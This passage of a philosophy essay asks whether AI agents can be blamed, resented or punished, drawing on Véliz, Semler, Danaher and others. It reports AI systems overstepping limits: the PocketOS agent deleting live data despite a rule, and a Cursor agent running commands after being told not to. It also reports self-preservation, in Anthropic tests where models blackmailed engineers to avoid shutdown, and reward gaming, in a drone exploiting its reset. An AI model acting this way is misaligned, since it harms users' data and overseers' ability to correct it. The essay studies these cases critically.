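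In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary being that is physically identical to a human and behaves like one but has no experiences. It might give to charity or betray a friend, but it would never feel empathy or remorse. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that such a being couldn't be a moral agent, and that algorithms are like zombies in the relevant way. If you ask a zombie to stop stepping on your foot because it hurts, it may move, but Véliz doubts that a being that has never felt pain would move for the reason you gave. For a machine without feelings, she writes, values are only "items on a list", perhaps with numbers to rank them.

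In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) replies that none of the abilities a moral agent needs requires conscious experience. A teacher can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any desire for it. Someone who had never felt pain would lack part of the concept, but could still know that people in pain want it to stop, that causing pain is bad, and how pain affects what people do. We can know that making an octopus suffer is wrong, and why, without being able to imagine what its suffering is like.

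For Véliz, someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour, because they know what it is like to be hurt. Semler doubts that people get their moral understanding by extrapolating in this way. If you have been sad but never depressed, a depressed friend may reasonably object when you say you know what they are going through, but you can still understand that their condition matters. However, everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim that one could is partly speculative.

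Semler's argument makes it plausible that a machine without feelings could recognise moral reasons and act on them, but it is less clear that such a machine could show disregard for anyone. Travis put money he wanted for himself ahead of a man's life. If Tesber can't enjoy or suffer anything, the profit does it no good, so it can't have been selfish. Still, not all disregard is selfish. A fanatic may sacrifice strangers to a cause without gaining anything, and the strangers' families can fittingly resent the fanatic. However, the fanatic cares about the cause, and Véliz would deny that Tesber cares about profit.

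Véliz thinks the burden of proof is on anyone who claims that algorithms are sentient. She also warns that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who made them may escape blame. That risk is a good reason to be careful about what we say in public, but it doesn't show that the machine is blameless.

### Making demands of a machine

Resentment usually involves a demand for better treatment, and there is little point in making a demand of something that can't understand it. Véliz wrote in 2021 that you can't persuade an algorithm by giving it reasons, only program it. Language models have made this claim much less obvious, because a user can explain in plain words why an action would be wrong, and the model may then act differently.

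A machine may not deserve resentment, even for behavior that would be insolent in a person. Crane describes an earlier incident in which a user told Cursor's agent, in capital letters, not to run anything. The agent acknowledged the instruction and immediately ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team called this a critical bug in the feature meant to enforce such limits, which seems a more natural description than insolence.

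Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues that language models trained on human ratings can't be governed by norms, whether or not they are conscious. The training combines accuracy, politeness, safety and other values into a single score, so according to Sarma, the model can treat a prohibition only as one consideration to weigh against others. A human pilot whose instruments contradict each other can stop because it would be impermissible to go on, but such a model would stop only if stopping scored better.

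The PocketOS agent did treat a firm rule as optional, but Sarma infers too quickly how a model works from how it was trained. Developers use the score to adjust the model during training. The trained model doesn't have to calculate the score each time it acts, and it may have learned some limits it never weighs against other goals. Similarly, natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, yet it produced people who keep promises even when doing so harms them badly. We would have to test a model to find out whether it treats a prohibition as absolute.

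Sparrow and Flenady raise a related doubt about whether machines can assert anything. Following the philosopher Robert Brandom, they hold that to assert something is to commit yourself to defending it with reasons and acting accordingly. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but shows no sign of wanting to leave doesn't really mean it. A parrot trained to say "red" when it sees something red may be a reliable detector, but it isn't making a claim either. Sparrow and Flenady think machines are like the parrot. A machine can't be responsible for its output, so that output counts as testimony only if a human vouches for it. When no one can, they call the result a *testimony gap*.

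This helps to explain why the PocketOS confession is odd. If a contractor admits that they should have asked first, you can expect them to ask next time, and you have a new complaint if they don't. The agent's admission creates no such expectation. An exchange with the agent can read like a quarrel, but you can't later hold the agent to what it said, because its next run may start with no record of the conversation unless someone saves it and gives it to the agent again.

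Sparrow and Flenady derive the testimony gap by assuming that machines are blameless, so the gap isn't independent evidence that they are. Some of the gap may also shrink as machines improve. Sparrow and Flenady point out that ChatGPT could report that a red thing can't be green but couldn't stop at a red light. But an agent that reports that a storage volume holds live data, and then leaves the volume alone, does act on what it says. If agents also remembered what they had said and reliably kept to it, it would be harder to deny that they stand behind their words.

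### Remorse without a face

Sparrow and Flenady's own reason for thinking that machines can't be responsible is that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine that person feeling remorse, and imagine feeling remorse ourselves for having blamed them unjustly. Drawing on Wittgenstein, they add that our talk of remorse depends on faces, voices and bodies. We tell whether someone is sorry or merely annoyed at the consequences partly by watching and listening to them talk about what they did. In something that looked like a filing cabinet, they argue, there would be no difference between real remorse and a pretence of it.

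But we also learn about remorse from what people do. Suppose a thief writes to his victim, pays back the money and lives honestly for the next twenty years. The victim could be fairly sure that the thief was sorry without ever seeing his face. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that we understand the letters only because we already know what human remorse looks like. That would explain why remorse is hard to recognise in a machine, but not why a machine couldn't feel it. They acknowledge that their account is controversial.

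Resentment may not require that its target can feel guilt, since Graham's account, unlike Rosen's, allows us to resent even a company, which feels none. A company can still do much of what guilt leads people to do, such as admitting the wrong, paying the victim and changing its practices. The PocketOS agent, as far as anyone knows, feels no guilt either. It could write an admission, but it had no money to pay anyone and no power to retrain itself, so it also lacked most of what could take the place of guilt.

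### Values that someone else installed

Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä object that robots can't be responsible because engineers gave them their goals and values. They compare a robot to a person who has been manipulated into wanting to do wrong.

Altehenger and colleagues reply that a trait's origin doesn't change what the trait is. If evil neuroscientists had made Travis ruthless, punishing him might be unfair, but running the man over would still be ruthless. They add that humans also start life with desires they didn't choose and acquire new ones through learning, as some machines do.

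Training a model is reasonably comparable to raising a child, up to a point. We call someone kind even if their parents deliberately raised them to be kind. But parents have limited control, and a child can argue with them and reject their values as an adult. A developer can test many versions of a model, discard the ones it dislikes and retrain the rest. This extra control gives us more reason to hold the developer responsible for a model's values, but it doesn't show that the values aren't the model's own.

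Training a model also differs from the usual examples of manipulation, in which someone replaces values that a person already had and the new ones don't seem to be really theirs. A model may never have had settled values for its developer to replace. It is more like JoJo, the dictator's son, whose cruelty is his own even if he isn't accountable for it. The same would be true of a model that couldn't recognise what was wrong with its training. So the objection fails against attributability, but it may succeed against accountability if models can't respond to moral reasons that conflict with what they have learned.

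### Do current models respond to moral reasons?

The best evidence comes from experiments at Anthropic, where researchers put models from several companies in fictional dilemmas and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for training that would prevent this. In one experiment, the researchers trained older Claude models to give good advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, in which the user could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight. The models' own misconduct in the fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though the training dilemmas were the users' and not the models'. Training on cases much like the test also improved the models' scores on the test, but not their results in separate audits of their behavior.

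Including reasons also helped. According to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on examples of good responses reduced the rate of blackmail from 22 to 15 percent, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3 percent.

Training on advice about other people's dilemmas should have made little difference to what the models did in their own if they had only memorised a list of forbidden acts. The results make more sense if training strengthened something general, such as a desire, in Arpaly and Schroeder's sense, not to coerce people. Véliz could reply that the models learned to imitate people who care, and the experiments can't rule that out. A change produced by training also doesn't show that a model responds to reasons, since a drug might make someone kinder too. A model responds to reasons if, once trained, it notices what matters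 morally in unfamiliar situations and acts on it.

Models don't always do this. The training on cases much like the test didn't carry over to the separate audits, and the PocketOS deletion may be another failure of the same kind. In a companion post also titled *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic reported that Opus 4 had resorted to blackmail in up to 96 percent of cases, but that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had a perfect score on the blackmail test. Those models apparently include the one that deleted PocketOS's data, so a model can apparently refuse to blackmail in a story and still be careless with a real company's records.

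People are inconsistent too. A manager may be careful about money and careless about safety, and we can still blame the manager for the carelessness. But if small differences in instructions make a model careful in one product and reckless in another, its character is hard to identify. For now, the evidence suggests that models respond to moral reasons in some situations, but too unevenly to infer much about a model's character from one bad act.

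### What a blameworthy machine would be like

These views imply very different requirements for a blameworthy machine and differ on whether better training could ever produce one.

| View | A machine would be blameworthy if it did wrong and... | Could training alone produce one? |
|---|---|---|
| Altehenger and colleagues | acted as it did because it lacked a concern it could easily have had | Yes, and some may already exist |
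| Semler | could recognise, understand and act on moral reasons, with or without feelings | Perhaps, but it would be difficult |
| Véliz | could feel pleasure and pain, and so care about others | Only if training could produce feelings |
| Tollon | could weigh other people's interests and appreciate why the harm was wrong | Unclear |
| Sparrow and Flenady | could show remorse and stand behind its words | No, because it would need an expressive body |
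| Sarma | could stop at a prohibition whatever it stood to gain by going on | Not training by human ratings |
| Hakli and Mäkelä | had a character that nobody had designed | No |

Only the first view gives much support for blaming the PocketOS agent, and it supports disapproval rather than resentment. The deletion may be reckless in roughly the sense that a style of driving can be reckless. Resentment would also require the agent to understand the demand behind the resentment, and an agent that acknowledges an instruction and then ignores it gives us little reason to think it understands that demand.

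The choice between these views could become more pressing with a future agent that remembers its past work, keeps its promises and refuses orders it considers cruel. Suppose this agent deletes a hospital's records because checking them first would have taken too long. When the staff complain, it admits it was wrong, helps rebuild the records and never takes that shortcut again. Semler would probably consider the agent blameworthy. Véliz would still want to know whether it feels anything, and its behavior couldn't settle that, because a zombie would behave the same way.

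## Blaming or punishing machines for the good it does

Some philosophers and lawyers think we can decide whether to blame or punish a machine without first settling whether the machine deserves it. They would decide by what blame or punishment could achieve, such as safer machines or support for victims.

### Six functions of blame

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, begin with the observation that blame between people does several useful things. If it would still do enough of them with a new kind of target, they argue, we have a reason to extend it to that target. They apply this only to machines that are agents in List's minimal sense, a low bar that toddlers and many animals also clear. They consider six functions:

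| Function | What blame does between people | Does it survive when the target is an AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Gives the guilty the suffering they deserve | No, because blame doesn't hurt a machine |
| Changing behavior | Leads the wrongdoer to act better | Yes, if the machine can learn from blame |
| Conversation | Starts a discussion of what was wrong with the act | Yes, at least among people |
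| Protest | Puts on record that the treatment was unacceptable | Yes |
| Signaling | Shows what the blamer values and whose side they are on | Yes |
| Managing relationships | Adjusts trust and expectations after a breach | Yes, to a large extent |

They don't regret losing retribution, because they reject the idea that it is good in itself for the guilty to suffer.

They describe two ways blame could change a machine's behavior. The machine could pass complaints to a human supervisor who reprograms it, or learn from a large collection of examples of blame. They think a machine might even learn better from blame than a person would, because it wouldn't be weak-willed or respond to criticism by accusing someone else. The PocketOS agent did accept the criticism, but Crane's reproach probably taught it nothing, because a conversation doesn't normally change the underlying model unless the developer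 later trains on it.

One example of blame as protest and signaling involves a self-driving car that puts getting its customers home quickly ahead of pedestrians' safety. Pedestrians who condemn the car make it clear that their safety matters, even if the car understands none of it. Blame can also prompt moral conversation when its target can't understand it. People still condemn slaveholders who died long ago, and this helps the living think about right and wrong.

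But the slaveholders deserved condemnation, which seems to be part of why condemning them has a point. If someone condemned a landslide, onlookers would be puzzled rather than informed about that person's values. Altehenger and Menges could answer that the car, unlike a landslide, ranks one goal above another, and that the pedestrians are protesting that ranking. This is a fair reply, but somebody chose the ranking or failed to notice it, and the pedestrians could make the same protest to the manufacturer, who can change it.

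Altehenger and Menges draw their account of relationships from T. M. Scanlon, for whom blaming someone means, roughly, judging that they have damaged a relationship and adjusting your attitudes to match. Imagine that an AI system replaces a butler and draws up the staff plan for a large house. It works well for years, then starts neglecting the plan to search the internet for bargains, which leads to quarrels and needless dismissals. The owners stop relying on it and order a new one. Altehenger and Menges count this as blame. But I would also stop relying on a watch that loses ten minutes a day, and I wouldn't be blaming the watch. Deciding how far to trust something is compatible with taking what Strawson calls the objective attitude toward it.

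Altehenger and Menges claim only that there is a *pro tanto* reason to blame machines, one that other considerations can outweigh. Showing that a practice has benefits doesn't show that they exceed its drawbacks. One drawback may be that people who are busy blaming a machine overlook the designer or company that was at fault.

### The wrong kind of reason

None of these benefits can make resentment of a machine fitting, just as an offer of a thousand dollars can't make a house spider dangerous. Pamela Hieronymi, a philosopher who has written about reasons of the wrong kind, discussed Altehenger and Menges's argument with Bradford Cokelet in *Should We Blame AI?*, an episode of his podcast. Her earlier work explains the problem by treating an attitude as an answer to a question. When you resent someone, you have in part concluded that they showed you disregard. Evidence about what they did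 helps settle whether that is true, but the good your resentment might do does not.

Altehenger and Menges agree that blame is fully appropriate only when its target is blameworthy, and they leave open whether machines ever are. But they argue that blaming the innocent is usually wrong because it hurts them, and this concern disappears if blame can't hurt a machine. This answers the charge that blaming machines is unfair, but not the charge that it is inaccurate. Fear of a harmless spider is likewise inaccurate without being unfair to the spider.

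Benefits can still justify *acting* as if someone were to blame. A parent may scold a toddler for hitting because scolding works, without believing that the toddler deserves it. Similarly, a pedestrian may have good reason to shout at a self-driving car if shouting does some good, even if the car doesn't deserve it.

However, blaming machines for the good it does makes the blame a weaker signal. Altehenger and Menges say that blame is informative partly because it is almost automatic and therefore hard to fake. If someone blames a car only after considering the benefits, their blame is calculated and tells onlookers much less. The signal works best when people blame machines without thinking about what blame achieves, but then they may simply be making a mistake.

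### Blame as a diagnostic signal

Institutions can also learn from public blame of AI without endorsing it. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, hold that AI systems can't be morally responsible, but they don't want institutions to dismiss such blame as scapegoating. They compare it to telemetry, the data a machine sends back about its own condition.

In 2023, families of deceased patients sued the American insurer UnitedHealth. They allege that the company used an algorithm, nH Predict, to deny care that doctors had approved, and that it knew the tool had a 90 percent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients to appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every coverage decision and used the tool only as a guide.

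Killoran and Park sort complaints about AI into three kinds, each of which points to a different failure:

- *Ignorance*: people say they don't know how the system works. This suggests that its makers or operators haven't explained it well enough.
- *Diminished control*: people say the system overruled them or left them no way to intervene. This suggests that an institution has given it too much authority.
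- *Condemnation*: people say the system did something that should never happen. This suggests that its design, training or use allowed a breach of shared norms.

This proposal avoids the objection about the wrong kind of reason because it recommends listening to blame rather than joining in. Misplaced blame can still be a reason to investigate, just as a smoke alarm set off by burnt toast is a reason to check the kitchen even though there is no fire.

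But the complaints may misidentify what went wrong. Killoran and Park base their categories on earlier studies of how people blame AI, and their article doesn't test whether each kind of complaint accompanies the failure it is supposed to reveal. A patient might say "the algorithm refused me" when a human reviewer made the decision, and the two sides dispute whether that happened at UnitedHealth. Investigators can start from complaints, but they still need the company's records to find out what happened.

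### Accountability without an inner life

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, by researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto, proposes a way to hold AI agents accountable without deciding whether they are conscious or rational. It treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society assigns for practical purposes. A society can assign these separately, so it could make an AI agent answerable for damage without giving it a vote, or protect it without giving it any duties.

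Maritime law already does something similar. A ship can cause enormous damage while its owner is in another country or hidden behind shell companies. Courts can therefore arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim, without assuming that the ship is conscious.

An AI agent is harder to arrest than a person because it may be able to copy itself and start again under a new name. One proposal would therefore require agents to register before doing business. A court could then revoke an agent's registration, and other agents and the providers of AI models would refuse to deal with it. The agent might also have to hold money or insurance to cover the harm it could cause. In one version of the proposal, penalties apply only to the individual agent and its operator. In another, they also apply to the agents that were supposed to supervise it, and any new agents it creates come under closer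 scrutiny.

This would help victims get paid when no owner can be found. But "accountable" here means only that someone can impose consequences on the agent, whereas earlier it meant that others can fittingly resent the agent. I think this difference matters in practice, though a pragmatist might disagree. Even after the court has sold the ship, people whose relatives drowned will still want to know whether the captain was drunk.

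### Punishment without suffering

Zac Cogley argues in The Gradient that future military robots could be worth punishing even if they can't feel pain. He imagines giving them *machine guilt*, an internal state that represents an act as wrong, registers how serious it was, and causes the robot to revise how it judges such acts. Because he grants that punishment in the strict sense has to harm its target, he uses "punishment*" for disabling or destroying a robot in a way that expresses condemnation.

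Cogley then considers the usual reasons for punishing people, which are to deter others, restore trust, condemn the act or teach the offender. He thinks punishment* could do all of these. If pain matters only because it helps people learn, a robot that learns without pain is an improvement. If we want wrongdoers to suffer because we enjoy it, he thinks we should question that desire rather than worry that robots can't satisfy it.

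Cogley also believes that these robots would deserve blame, so he doesn't rely on effects alone. But he concedes near the end that engineers could build a robot that corrects itself as soon as someone tells it that it did wrong, in which case punishing* it would teach it nothing more. The remaining reasons to punish* would concern the people watching.

In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, Abbott and Sarch (2019) consider whether criminal law could convict a machine. They open with Random Darknet Shopper, a program by two artists that received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend at an online market. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport for an exhibition. Swiss police seized the program and its purchases, and later returned everything but the Ecstasy.

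In that case the people who supplied the money were easy to find. Abbott and Sarch are more interested in what they call *Hard AI Crimes*, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a human did it, but no identifiable person acted with criminal fault. They think punishing the machine could have two main benefits. Destroying a valuable system would give its developers, owners and users a reason to prevent such harms, and a conviction would show victims that the state takes their rights seriously.

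Most crimes require a guilty mind, which is an obvious legal obstacle to convicting an AI. Legislators could create strict liability offences for AI, which would require no proof of intent or carelessness. Such offences are often unjust to people because they brand the innocent as wrongdoers, but Abbott and Sarch think this objection doesn't apply to a machine without feelings or interests. They also note that a conviction expresses condemnation because criminal law usually reserves it for culpable acts. Convicting machines without fault could therefore weaken the condemnation that was supposed to justify convicting them.

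In the end they decide against punishing AI because it would require radical changes to the law, might encourage the idea that machines have rights, and could harm innocent owners. They prefer modest changes to the criminal law that applies to people, perhaps with broader civil liability. They found no evidence in 2019 that Hard AI Crimes were common, but accept that the balance could change as AI does more.

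### Why penalties misfire

A penalty can deter a machine only if the prospect of it affects what the machine does. Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, describe engineers who were training a drone to fly to the center of a circle. Whenever the drone left the circle, someone switched it off and carried it back inside. The drone soon began to turn around and fly out when it came near the edge. It had learned that leaving the circle was a quick way to get closer to the center, so the engineers' response to its mistake had worked as a reward.

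A programmer can build a legal rule into a machine as an absolute ban or as a fine to be weighed against the benefits of breaking the rule. A car with an absolute ban on running red lights will stay put even if a truck is about to hit it from behind. A car that weighs the fine will run the light whenever the benefit is large enough. Human drivers usually take the rule seriously but understand that it has exceptions. A fine also won't affect a machine that isn't designed to make money, such as a parole algorithm designed to minimise reoffending, unless someone converts the fine into a quantity the machine uses.

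Courts sometimes order wrongdoers to hand over all their profits, partly because losing them all has a strong psychological effect on people, which it may not have on a machine. Suppose a trading agent can make $1,000 from a forbidden trade and regulators catch half of these trades. If a court takes back only the profit, the agent still makes $500 per trade on average. An agent that maximises profit will keep making the trade unless the total penalty for getting caught exceeds $2,000. Lemley and Casey add that writing such penalties into software as prices can backfire, because jurors may be horrified to learn that a carmaker's code put a price on pedestrians' lives.

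Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor are more optimistic. They propose moving the discussion of Hard AI Crimes from blame to deterrence, because a machine that counts penalties against an action can respond to them even if nobody can meaningfully blame it. This may be right about a trading agent with a clear financial goal, but it applies less clearly to an agent like the one at PocketOS, which had no money and was trying to finish a coding task.

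Lemley and Casey wrote that robots can't directly obey court orders unless someone translates the orders into computer code. Many agents built on language models can now read an order in plain English. But the PocketOS agent didn't follow a plain instruction not to run destructive commands, so the main difficulty now is that machines don't reliably follow the prohibitions they can read.

### Retraining, deletion and loss of assets

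The sanctions that people propose for machines do quite different things:

| Sanction | Does it deter? | Does it condemn? | Does it repair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Only the company that pays for it | Only if an official body orders it as a response to a wrong | It may fix the fault, but it doesn't compensate anyone |
| Deletion | Owners and developers, who lose a valuable system | It can, if it is public and someone explains the reason | It removes a danger, but it doesn't compensate anyone |
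| Loss of assets | Whoever supplied the assets, and perhaps an agent that values them | Weakly, since it resembles a bill | It compensates victims, up to the value of the assets |

A developer would retrain a machine to fix any serious fault, whether or not anybody thought the machine was to blame. If Anthropic trained a model to check what a storage volume contains before deleting it, this would be a repair, and calling it a punishment would not change its effect on the model.

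It is hard to say what should be deleted as a punishment. Deleting the records of the run that erased PocketOS's data would achieve nothing, and deleting the whole model would take it away from many customers it had never harmed. Deletion could deter the machine itself only if the machine wanted to survive, and the blackmail in Anthropic's experiments suggests that giving it that desire would be dangerous.

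Giving agents assets creates a similar problem. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* cites an argument by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein that AI systems with property would have something to lose, so the law could deter them as it deters people and companies. But an agent that cares about its property also has a reason to hide it or move it to a copy of itself before a court can act. If an agent doesn't care, its assets serve only to compensate victims, which is useful but requires no theory of machine punishment.

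### A shield for the maker

The most serious problem with blaming or punishing machines is that it may protect the people who made them. Killoran and Park warn that a hospital or insurer can use "autonomous decision-making" as a defense, saying that the algorithm made the decision even though the organization's own staff chose the algorithm and decided how to use it.

Altehenger and Menges make three replies to the worry that blaming machines shields the people or companies at fault. First, their argument gives us a reason to blame machines, but one that can be outweighed, so they can agree that we should sometimes blame only the company. Second, sometimes no person or company is at fault, so there is nobody to shield. Third, a victim sometimes needs support at once, when the real culprit isn't there. Suppose a robot waiter serves white customers before everyone else. Another customer who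 objects on the spot shows the victims that someone is on their side, and a letter to the manufacturer a week later wouldn't do that.

The last reply is a good reason to speak up, but the customer can say "this is unacceptable" and ask for the manager without accusing the robot. The second reply is harder to use, because people rarely know right after an accident whether a company was at fault. If the public had decided in the first week after the Uber crash that the car was to blame, there might have been less pressure to examine the company.

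Punishment could also shield a company financially. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* takes the idea of a fund for each agent from the Roman *peculium*, money a slaveowner set aside for a slave to do business with. The owner's liability for that business was capped at the value of the fund. Suppose the law copied this limit, and an agent with a fund of $50,000 caused a loss of $1 million. The victims would bear $950,000 of it. The owner would also have had no financial reason to spend $100,000 on a safeguard certain to prevent the loss, because it would have saved the owner at most $50,000. A fund that guarantees a minimum payment, with the owner still liable for the rest, would avoid this.

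Deleting the machine could destroy evidence, because investigators could no longer rerun it and might never learn that its developer had ignored an obvious flaw. A company in that position might welcome a court order to delete its product.

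## The desire for retribution and whether it should count

Even if a court orders a harmful AI agent deleted and a fund pays the victims, people may still feel that someone has escaped punishment. Danaher built his 2016 argument for a retribution gap around this feeling. He thinks compensation gaps are fairly easy to close, because the law can make companies pay without proof of fault and the state can run an insurance fund. But neither measure makes anyone deserve punishment.

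### Danaher's argument

The argument has six steps:

1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look for someone to blame and punish, either the agent or whoever is responsible for it. Many philosophers think this is the right response.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more and more of these outcomes.
3. So people will want to blame and punish robots, or the people who make and program them.
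4. But neither the robots nor these people will be appropriate targets.
5. If people look for an appropriate target and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will create a retribution gap.

The first three steps are mainly predictions about what people will want. Step 1 also mentions what many philosophers believe, but that doesn't show that they are right. Step 4 makes the moral claim, which is about what makers and machines deserve. Step 5 then defines the gap as a mismatch between the retribution people will want and what makers and machines deserve.

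One objection to step 2 is that robots may be safer than people. Danaher replies that they won't be perfect, so robots that take over enough tasks will cause more harm in total even if each task becomes safer.

Step 4 depends on Danaher's demanding standard that people deserve retribution only if they intended a harm or were reckless or grossly negligent about it. Someone at PocketOS who left a key in the wrong file through ordinary carelessness might then deserve a reproach but not punishment. Danaher adds that large teams build advanced robots, so each member bears only a small share of any blame. But he claims only that deserving targets will be hard to find, not that none will exist. A firm that knows how often its agent destroys data and still leaves out a cheap safeguard is reckless, and could deserve punishment even by his standard.

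### How people choose a punishment

For step 1, Danaher relies largely on experiments by the psychologists Kevin Carlsmith and John Darley. *Incapacitation and Just Deserts as Motives for Punishment* (Darley, Carlsmith and Robinson, 2000) tested whether people punish to protect the public or to give offenders what they deserve. Participants read ten descriptions of crimes that ranged from petty theft to assassination and varied in how likely the offender was to reoffend. They chose harsher punishments for more serious crimes but largely ignored the risk of reoffending.

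Carlsmith, Darley and Robinson (2002), in *Why Do We Punish?*, found much the same for deterrence. Deterring a crime that usually goes undetected requires a higher penalty, but participants paid little attention to the chance of detection. In one study, 351 people expressed strong support for deterrence but then seemed to choose sentences based entirely on what the offender deserved.

These participants were sentencing human offenders who had clearly done wrong, so the results don't show how much people want a culprit when a harm may not have one.

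*The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence* (Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr, 2014) comes closer to that question. In a game for real money, 111 men could entrust some of it to a partner. The entrusted sum was enlarged, and the partner returned half of it, a quarter of it or nothing. The men could then pay to reduce the partner's earnings. In some rounds the partner would never learn about the punishment, so it couldn't teach the partner anything. The men still punished partners who had returned nothing, though less than when the partner would find out. They also punished less when a computer had made the partner's decision. So the men had some desire for retribution alone, but it was weaker when the partner hadn't chosen to wrong them.

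In other experiments, Molnar and colleagues found very little evidence that people want merely to make wrongdoers suffer. People who would otherwise have punished harshly were willing to punish less if they could tell the wrongdoer the reason for the punishment. This result is hard to reconcile with the hidden punishments in Zurich, but in both sets of experiments people cared about getting a message across.

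How researchers ask about retribution also affects how much support they find for it. Bauer and Poama (2020), in *Does suffering suffice?*, surveyed about 900 people. Only 12 percent mentioned suffering when describing the main aim of punishment in their own words, and 24 percent put giving offenders what they deserve at the top of a list of aims. Yet 70 percent leaned toward "yes" when asked directly whether offenders deserve to suffer even if no good comes of it.

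Bauer and Poama also described a rapist serving a ten-year sentence, and asked participants to rate from 0 to 10 how far justice had been done. Ratings were about 0.6 points higher if he was very unhappy in prison than if he was very happy, but about 1.2 points higher if he wrote apologies and asked to work for an organisation that helps victims. (The longer description of his apologies may explain some of the difference.)

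People may care less about punishment when they can help the victim. In five studies with about 1,000 participants, people no longer favoured punishment once they could compensate the victim as fully as the experiment allowed (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019, *Why we don't always punish*). Across six experiments, uninvolved people preferred compensation to punishment (van Doorn, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2018, *An exploration of third parties' preference for compensation over punishment*).

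Danaher calls humans "innate retributivists", which makes retributive feelings sound more uniform than they are. Many people have these feelings, but they seem to be strongest when someone chose to do wrong, and they often come with a wish for repentance or repair.

### When nobody has escaped punishment

Danaher concedes that a strict retributivist might not see any gap. Retributivists think culpable people should be punished because they deserve it. If nobody is culpable for what a robot did, nobody has escaped a deserved punishment.

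Suppose a family believes that an arsonist burned down their house, but investigators find that lightning did. The family may still want to see an arsonist in prison, even though there was none. The "gap" here is an unfulfilled wish, not an injustice. Danaher accepts this, but argues that such wishes can have three important consequences.

One risk is scapegoating, where people may punish someone who doesn't deserve it. Companies may also exploit the desire to punish. Danaher mentions a scene from the sitcom *Fawlty Towers* in which Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. If people could satisfy their desire by punishing robots in this way, makers would have a reason to design robots that attract blame, perhaps by making them look more human.

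Another possible consequence is a loss of trust in the law. Danaher draws on Paul Robinson's theory of "empirical desert". *Putting Desert in Its Place*, by Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein, describes this as the theory that people are more likely to obey a legal system they see as morally credible. If people are sure that someone deserves punishment for a death but the courts never find anyone responsible, they may lose respect for the courts or take revenge themselves.

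But a series of harms without culprits could also help critics of retribution by making the public more willing to consider other responses. Canato (2025), in *Collective Risk Allocation and Restorative Justice in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the responsibility gap as a reason to look beyond punishment to restorative approaches, which try to repair the harm.

These last two predictions depend on how far people's ideas about punishment can change. If these ideas are fixed, as Robinson's critics take him to believe, people may lose trust in the law whenever it departs from them. If they depend on culture, as the critics hold, people may come to accept that some harms have no culprit.

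### Kraaijeveld's debunking reply

Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, accepts most of Danaher's predictions, but argues that a desire for retribution does nothing to justify it. He adapts an evolutionary argument by the philosopher Isaac Wiegman:

1. Anger makes it seem worthwhile to punish a wrongdoer whatever the effects.
2. Humans evolved this kind of anger because punishing wrongdoers had useful effects, such as deterring further attacks.
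3. So punishment would seem worthwhile in itself whether or not it really was.
4. So the fact that it seems worthwhile in itself isn't evidence that it is.

This undermines one kind of evidence for retribution without showing that retribution is wrong. Kraaijeveld accepts that another argument might justify retribution, but he thinks this is very unlikely when nobody is truly to blame.

Kraaijeveld also worries about what people do when they follow these intuitions. After a self-driving Uber killed Elaine Herzberg, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tires. The vans belonged to Waymo, which had no part in her death. Kraaijeveld admits that we can't be certain the attackers wanted retribution, but he considers the case a likely example of scapegoating.

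People can't simply decide not to have an intuition, but Kraaijeveld thinks they can control it indirectly and therefore have a responsibility to. He compares retributive intuitions to implicit biases, which are automatic associations that may conflict with a person's considered beliefs. One way to weaken a bias is to rehearse a plan until it becomes a habit. For retribution, a person might plan to think that retribution isn't appropriate whenever they learn that a robot has done harm and they can't identify anyone to blame.

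This plan could lead people to give up too early, because there may be a culprit they haven't yet identified. In the first weeks after Herzberg's death, the public didn't know that Uber's software delayed emergency braking for a second. Anger can keep people asking questions, so it would be safer to rehearse a plan to withhold punishment until an investigation has established who was at fault.

### Does the argument prove too much?

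The evolutionary argument extends beyond robots, as Kraaijeveld accepts. If it works, the feeling that a murderer ought to suffer isn't evidence that the murderer ought to suffer either. People who already oppose retribution will welcome this, but others may take it as a sign that something is wrong with the argument.

Using evolutionary history to discredit the desire for retribution might also threaten beliefs that Kraaijeveld needs. Most of us think it is wrong to punish an innocent person, even if doing so would calm an angry crowd. This conviction may also have evolved because it was useful, perhaps by helping groups to cooperate. If that history discredited it, the only objection left to scapegoating would be its bad effects. He could reply that the conviction doesn't come from anger, but he would then have to explain why its history is less damaging.

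Fear presumably evolved because it kept our ancestors alive, which it could do only by responding to real dangers often enough. Similarly, anger could deter wrongdoers only if people usually directed it at them. So the origin of anger gives us some reason to trust it about who did wrong, but not about whether a wrongdoer's suffering is good in itself. The argument is therefore a greater threat to resentment as Rosen understands it, which includes the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer, than to resentment as Graham understands it, which doesn't.

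The evolutionary history of retributive feelings is still uncertain. *Retributive Sentiments Track Both Deterrent and Compensatory Concerns* (2026), which compares a small-scale society with a Western sample, suggests that these feelings are partly about getting compensation. That wouldn't restore their value as evidence, however, because compensation is also a useful effect.

We don't need the evolutionary argument to reject retribution when nobody is culpable. Retributivists already hold that only the culpable deserve punishment. That principle rules out punishing a blameless engineer without casting doubt on punishing a murderer.

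### What victims want

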